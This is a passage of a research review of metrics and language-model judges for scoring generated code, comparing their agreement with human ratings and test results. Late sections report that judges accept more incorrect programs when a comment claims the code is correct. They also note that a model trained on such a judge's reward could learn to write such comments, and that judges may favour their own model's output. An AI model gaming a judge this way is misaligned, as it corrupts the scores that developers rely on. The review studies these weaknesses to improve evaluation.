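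Dong and colleagues trained the model on 267,162 programs for APPS, a collection of programming contest problems. They trained it further for MBPP but not for HumanEval. The table gives Spearman correlations with the share of tests passed. The study did not include ChrF.

| | APPS | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
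| CodeScore, description only | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| CodeScore, reference only | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| CodeScore, both | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Running only the original tests | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

CodeScore needs the reference surprisingly little. On HumanEval, leaving it out lowers the correlation only from 0.66 to 0.62.

The APPS result is little evidence of whether CodeScore can tell correct programs from incorrect ones, because only 0.11% of the test programs (about 37 of 33,395) passed every test. CodeScore was mostly separating programs that failed some tests from programs that failed nearly all of them. The HumanEval result is more useful, because 16% of those programs passed every test and CodeScore had not been trained on them.

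Ten doctoral students saw 100 programs with their scores and rated how reasonable each score was from 0 to 5, but no programmer rated the programs themselves. The average rating was 3.4 for CodeScore, 2.2 for CodeBERTScore, 2.1 for CodeBLEU and 4.6 for the true share of tests passed. With this method, a metric can be rated poorly because of its scale as well as its mistakes. CodeBERTScore averaged 0.81 on the HumanEval programs, which passed only 37% of tests on average, so its scores would look too high even if it had ranked the programs perfectly.

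### A model trained on matching pairs

*MATCH* never uses a reference. One neural network turns the task description into a vector, and another does the same for the candidate. A further layer adjusts the two vectors, and their cosine similarity $f$ is the score. When the training data say whether each program is correct, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}1-f & \text{if the program is correct}\\ \max(0,\,f-m) & \text{if it is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

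Training therefore raises the similarity between a task and its correct programs, and lowers the task's similarity to incorrect programs until that similarity is below the margin $m$. CoNaLa has ratings instead of pass-or-fail labels, so training on it fits $(1+f)/2$ to the rating divided by 4.

| CoNaLa ratings | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH | 0.568 | 0.741 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.577 | 0.660 |
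| ChrF | 0.507 | 0.626 |
| BLEU | 0.148 | 0.286 |

MATCH was trained on part of these ratings and tested on the rest, so it could learn the raters' habits and the typical faults of the five models that wrote the answers. This gave it an advantage over BLEU and ChrF, which were not trained on any of the ratings or answers.

Even so, MATCH scores slightly lower than CodeBERTScore on Kendall's $\tau$, but higher on Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's $\rho$ (0.721 to 0.662). If $\tau$ compares only answers to the same question, as in the CodeBERTScore paper, and the other two coefficients cover all the answers together, MATCH may mainly have learned which questions tend to get good answers. That would not help anyone choose between two answers to one question. MATCH could also learn this easily if the random splits put some answers to a question in the training data and others in the test data.

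MATCH agrees better with test results. On HumanEval's Python problems its $\tau$ is 0.668, compared with 0.464 for CodeBERTScore, 0.439 for ChrF and 0.361 for BLEU. MATCH was again trained on programs from the same benchmark. Its lead over CodeScore is doubtful, because the MATCH paper reports a Spearman correlation on MBPP of 0.516 for MATCH and 0.488 for CodeScore with the description only, but Dong and colleagues had measured 0.572 for that version of CodeScore.

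### Prompting a model with a rubric

*ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 to rate programs, without any additional training. Each prompt covers one quality and gives a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the scale is nearly word for word the one that the CoNaLa raters used. The prompt then lists three steps: identify what the task requires, check whether the code covers it, and assign a score. GPT-3.5 has an advantage that no similarity metric has, because it is given the same task as the raters.

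Among answers to the same question, ICE-Score had a $\tau$ of 0.556 with the CoNaLa ratings, compared with 0.500 for CodeBERTScore, 0.458 for ChrF and 0.439 for BLEU. With GPT-4 as the judge, ICE-Score's $\tau$ rose to 0.612. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised the Pearson correlation across all answers from 0.65 to 0.70. ICE-Score's lead over other metrics was smaller when they were compared with test results instead of ratings. On HumanEval's Python problems, ICE-Score using GPT-3.5 without a reference had a $\tau$ of 0.279, compared with 0.276 for METEOR.

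In *CodeJudge*, Tong and Zhang (2024) argue that a language model should analyse a program before scoring it. For a yes-or-no verdict, the model first writes a report on which requirements the program fulfils, and a second prompt turns the report into a decision. For a graded score, the model looks for eight kinds of fault, ranging from negligible (a missing import) to fatal (a call to a function that doesn't exist), and more severe faults lower the score more. A missing import counts as negligible even though it makes a program fail its tests, so this scale is better suited to measuring helpfulness than strict correctness.

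In an example from Tong and Zhang, CodeJudge ranks a correct program above an incorrect one, while BLEU does the reverse. The task is to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. BLEU gives 0.23 to a correct program that uses its own loop and 0.78 to a program that resembles the reference but does not join the sorted letters. CodeJudge gives them 1 and 0.5. On the CoNaLa ratings, CodeJudge's $\tau$ was 0.538 with GPT-3.5 and 0.628 with the open model Llama 3 70B.

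*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-Judge, which averages several kinds of judgement by GPT-4o mini. The model can score the candidate program directly, recheck its reasons, compare the candidate with the reference, write tests and predict whether the candidate would pass them, or list the reference's essential properties and look for them in the candidate. SWE-Judge tries 57 combinations of these judgements on ten rated examples and keeps the one that agrees best with the ratings.

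Ten examples are a weak basis for this choice, since a sample that small could give a correlation anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.91 when the true value is 0.66. On CoNaLa the selection raised $\tau$ from 0.578 to 0.603. On the Hearthstone ratings, averaging all the judgements without selection did better on two of three coefficients. METEOR's $\tau$ there was 0.688, close to SWE-Judge's 0.704.

SWE-Judge's lead over ICE-Score on CoNaLa is also smaller than their average correlations suggest. Zhou, Kim and colleagues average three coefficients, and ICE-Score's average is low because its Pearson correlation is only 0.304, although its Spearman correlation is 0.662. This gap suggests that a few scores were far outside the scale, perhaps because software parsed the model's answers incorrectly. The two metrics' $\tau$ values are nearly equal, at 0.603 and 0.593.

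### The same ratings in five papers

All of the following values of Kendall's $\tau$ are for the CoNaLa ratings:

| | CodeBERTScore paper | Zhuo | Tong and Zhang | *MATCH* | Zhou, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.148 | 0.293 |
| ChrF (ChrF++ in the last column) | 0.470 | 0.458 | 0.457 | 0.507 | 0.474 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.421 |
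| ICE-Score | | 0.556 | 0.462 | 0.311 | 0.593 |
| *Model behind ICE-Score* | | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |

Only values in the same column can be safely compared. ICE-Score's results range from 0.311 to 0.593, and the lowest comes from the most capable of the three judge models, so the judge's ability cannot be the main reason for the variation. The treatment of ties may matter more, because ICE-Score can assign only five different scores and often produces ties.

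Zhuo argued that GPT-3.5 was unlikely to have seen the human ratings during training because they came out too late. That argument does not apply to newer models, which may have seen the ratings and so may also have an unfair advantage as judges on this dataset.

### Whether to show the judge a reference

A reference can help or harm, depending on what the score should predict. In each cell below, the first number is Kendall's $\tau$ without the reference and the second is $\tau$ with it, as measured by Tong and Zhang:

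| | CoNaLa ratings | HumanEval tests | APPS tests | BigCodeBench tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge, GPT-3.5 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.61 | 0.15, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.39 |
| CodeJudge, Llama 3 70B | 0.63, 0.57 | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.15, 0.39 | 0.30, 0.44 |
| ICE-Score, GPT-3.5 | 0.46, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.22 | 0.12, 0.32 |

In every case, giving the judge a reference improved agreement with test results and reduced agreement with the ratings. Tong and Zhang suggest that on CoNaLa the judges gave too much weight to differences between the candidate and the reference. The raters had also seen one snippet at a time, so their task was closer to that of a judge without the reference. The references were imperfect too, with an average rating of 3.4 out of 4. On hard contest problems, by contrast, the judges often could not work out what a correct program should do without a reference.

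Zhuo found a milder effect. With GPT-3.5, the reference made almost no difference on CoNaLa. With GPT-4, the reference lowered $\tau$ within questions from 0.612 to 0.592 but raised $\tau$ across all answers from 0.592 to 0.632. The HumanEval results for GPT-3.5 also improved only when Zhuo pooled all the problems. A reference may therefore help a judge more with applying the same standard to different tasks than with choosing between answers to one task.

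### Agreement between judges and people

Zhou, Kim and colleagues also compared SWE-Judge with individual raters. On CoNaLa, the average kappa was 0.241 between SWE-Judge and a rater, and 0.257 between two raters. On the Hearthstone programs, it was 0.351 between SWE-Judge and a rater, and 0.305 between two raters. They conclude that SWE-Judge could reliably replace human raters for code generation.

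Agreeing with a rater as well as another rater does is a modest achievement when raters agree so little. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.4, a perfect judge would correlate with each rater at √0.4, or 0.63, so a judge that reaches 0.4 is about as good as one more rater. Asking the same judge again also mostly repeats its errors instead of cancelling them out, as adding more human raters would.

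Studies often compare a judge's agreement with the raters' median to the raters' agreement with each other. This favours the judge, because the median is less noisy than one person's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by holding out each rater in turn and measuring that person's agreement with the median of the others.

The difference is large on their readability data, where nine students rated 124 Java methods and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23). If that is the reliability of one student's ratings, a student's ratings would have a correlation of 0.23 with another student's but about 0.40 with the average of the other eight. A judge with a correlation of 0.35 with the average would look better than a human if compared with the 0.23 and worse if compared with the 0.40.

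With the fairer comparison, the best judges from three earlier studies all scored below the human baseline overall. Only one of the studies was about code itself; the others covered code summaries and commit messages, which describe a change to code. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. A more capable model is not necessarily better at predicting judgements that vary with people's taste.

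For whole repositories, the best-known evidence is hard to interpret because the paper's text and table give different correlations between model and human scores. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *RPG*, two systems wrote imitations of six Python projects, such as pandas and Django. Models and people then estimated coverage (the share of the original's types of function that the imitation includes) and novelty (the share of the imitation's functions that fit none of those types). The text gives correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 for coverage and 0.44 to 0.78 for novelty, while the table gives 0.78 to 0.89 and 0.87 to 0.96.

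With only 12 repositories, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.94. By the human estimates, ZeroRepo, the system that Luo and colleagues propose, had higher coverage than Claude Code in all six projects. This large difference between systems raises the correlation. Among Claude Code's six repositories alone, the correlation between GPT-5's average scores and the human estimates is about 0.52. Neither measure shows whether the code works.

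### Missed errors

Luo and colleagues also had people check 200 of the judge's verdicts for each system. The judge decided whether a repository contained a correct implementation of a given algorithm, voting five times on each candidate. It recognised about 99% of the correct implementations. But the published rates imply that it also accepted 40 of the 54 cases where ZeroRepo's code had no correct implementation, and 28 of the 100 such cases for Claude Code. These errors remained despite the repeated voting, and they favoured ZeroRepo.

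Judges also miss bugs in short programs. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took one correct and one incorrect human solution to each of 200 easy contest problems in five languages. They removed all comments and asked models whether each program was correct. Then they made changes that don't affect what a program does. For Python, the table shows the percentage of correct programs that each judge accepted, followed by the percentage of incorrect ones:

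| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 84.7, 36.9 | 79.7, 36.5 | 64.2, 19.3 |
| Comment that the code is correct | 92.2, 49.0 | 88.1, 48.2 | 82.8, 34.7 |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 87.3, 44.6 | 84.3, 48.2 | 73.0, 31.0 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5, 17.5 | 68.8, 23.5 | 48.7, 14.5 |

GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the incorrect programs even when they had no misleading comments. These errors shrink the differences between models' scores. If GPT-4o scored programs by a model that solves half its problems, it would accept 60.8% of them. It would accept 65.6% from a model that solves 10 percentage points more, a difference of only 4.8 points.

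A comment can easily outweigh such a difference. If the first model began every program with the words "correct code", GPT-4o would accept 70.6% of them. To reach that score without the comment, the model would have to solve about 20 percentage points more of the problems. With similarity metrics, any comment that the reference lacks tends to lower the score instead.

Asking the judges to write test cases first did not remove these biases. The judges did not run the tests, so they could still be wrong about what the program would output. Tong and Zhang found that a judge told to think step by step sometimes repaired the program and then judged the repaired version. About half of the CodeJudge failures they inspected came from misreading the program's logic and a quarter from misreading the task. In the rest, the judge required error handling that the task didn't need.

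*CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) found that language models could misjudge programs for problems they were able to solve themselves. The best models scored only about 50 out of 100 on the benchmark's simplest task, measured by macro $F_1$, which averages a measure of accuracy over the possible verdicts. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that smaller and open models often accept incorrect code, and that verdicts depend on the prompt and the format of the task.

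These judges are from 2024 and early 2025. Current models understand code much better and probably miss fewer bugs, but the readability results show that newer models are not better at every kind of judgement. A judge that can run the program needs to guess less, though its score then depends on the tests it chooses.

### Order, length and the judge's own output

Some biases appear when a model judge compares two programs instead of scoring one. Moon and colleagues list the order and length of the answers among the known influences on model judges. Researchers can detect an order effect by presenting each pair in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes. Scoring each program separately avoids this effect, but the judge may then give both the same score.

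A judge may also favour programs written by the model it is based on. Luo and colleagues' data provide weak evidence of this. On 100 tasks, people estimated a pass rate of 62% for ZeroRepo's code, which o3-mini had written, and 33% for Claude Code's. As a judge, o3-mini estimated 69% and 36%, which is 7 points above people's estimate for its own code and 3 points above their estimate for Claude Code's. DeepSeek-V3.1 estimated 62% and 39%. With only 100 tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and ZeroRepo's code also differed from Claude Code's in other ways.

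Even a mild preference of this kind could affect a close ranking. Using a judge from a company whose models are not being compared is a sensible precaution, although models trained on similar data may have similar preferences.

### Replacing formulas with judges

The main advantage of judges is that they can recognise a correct program that looks nothing like the reference. They also work without a reference, and changing the prompt lets them assess usefulness, correctness or style. Judges using GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B agreed clearly better with the CoNaLa raters than ChrF did in the same papers. With GPT-3.5 and a simple prompt, the advantage could be very small, as in Tong and Zhang's results for ICE-Score (0.462) and ChrF (0.457).

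An advantage of a fixed formula is that anyone can recompute its scores years later. If a company changes or withdraws a language model, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. *MATCH*, for example, computed ICE-Score with GPT-4o because the GPT-3.5 version originally used was no longer accessible. A language model can also be persuaded by a comment in the program, which a formula can't be. This matters especially when the score serves as a reward in training, since the model being trained could learn to write comments that raise it. It could also learn to exploit BLEU, but only by imitating the reference programs.

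Even metrics computed by a formula can give different scores in different papers. BLEU's $\tau$ with the same CoNaLa ratings ranges from 0.148 to 0.439 across the five papers, partly because tokenisation and smoothing can change its scores. Others can reproduce a formula's scores only if researchers publish these settings and the references.

Judges can also be made reproducible by using an open model with stored weights, a published prompt and fixed sampling settings. Llama 3 70B, an open model, gave better results in CodeJudge than GPT-3.5 did. CodeScore, whose weights are public, is more reproducible still. Compared with BLEU on the APPS programs, CodeScore took about 44 times as long and running all the tests took about 20,700 times as long. But CodeScore learned from programs by models that are now old, and programs by current models may fail in different ways.

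*From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a review of model judges in software engineering, describes the research as at an early stage. Until judges are more reliable, a good way to use them is to correct their scores with a small sample of human ratings, as Gao and colleagues do. This prevents a judge's systematic preference for comments or for one model's style from determining the ranking.
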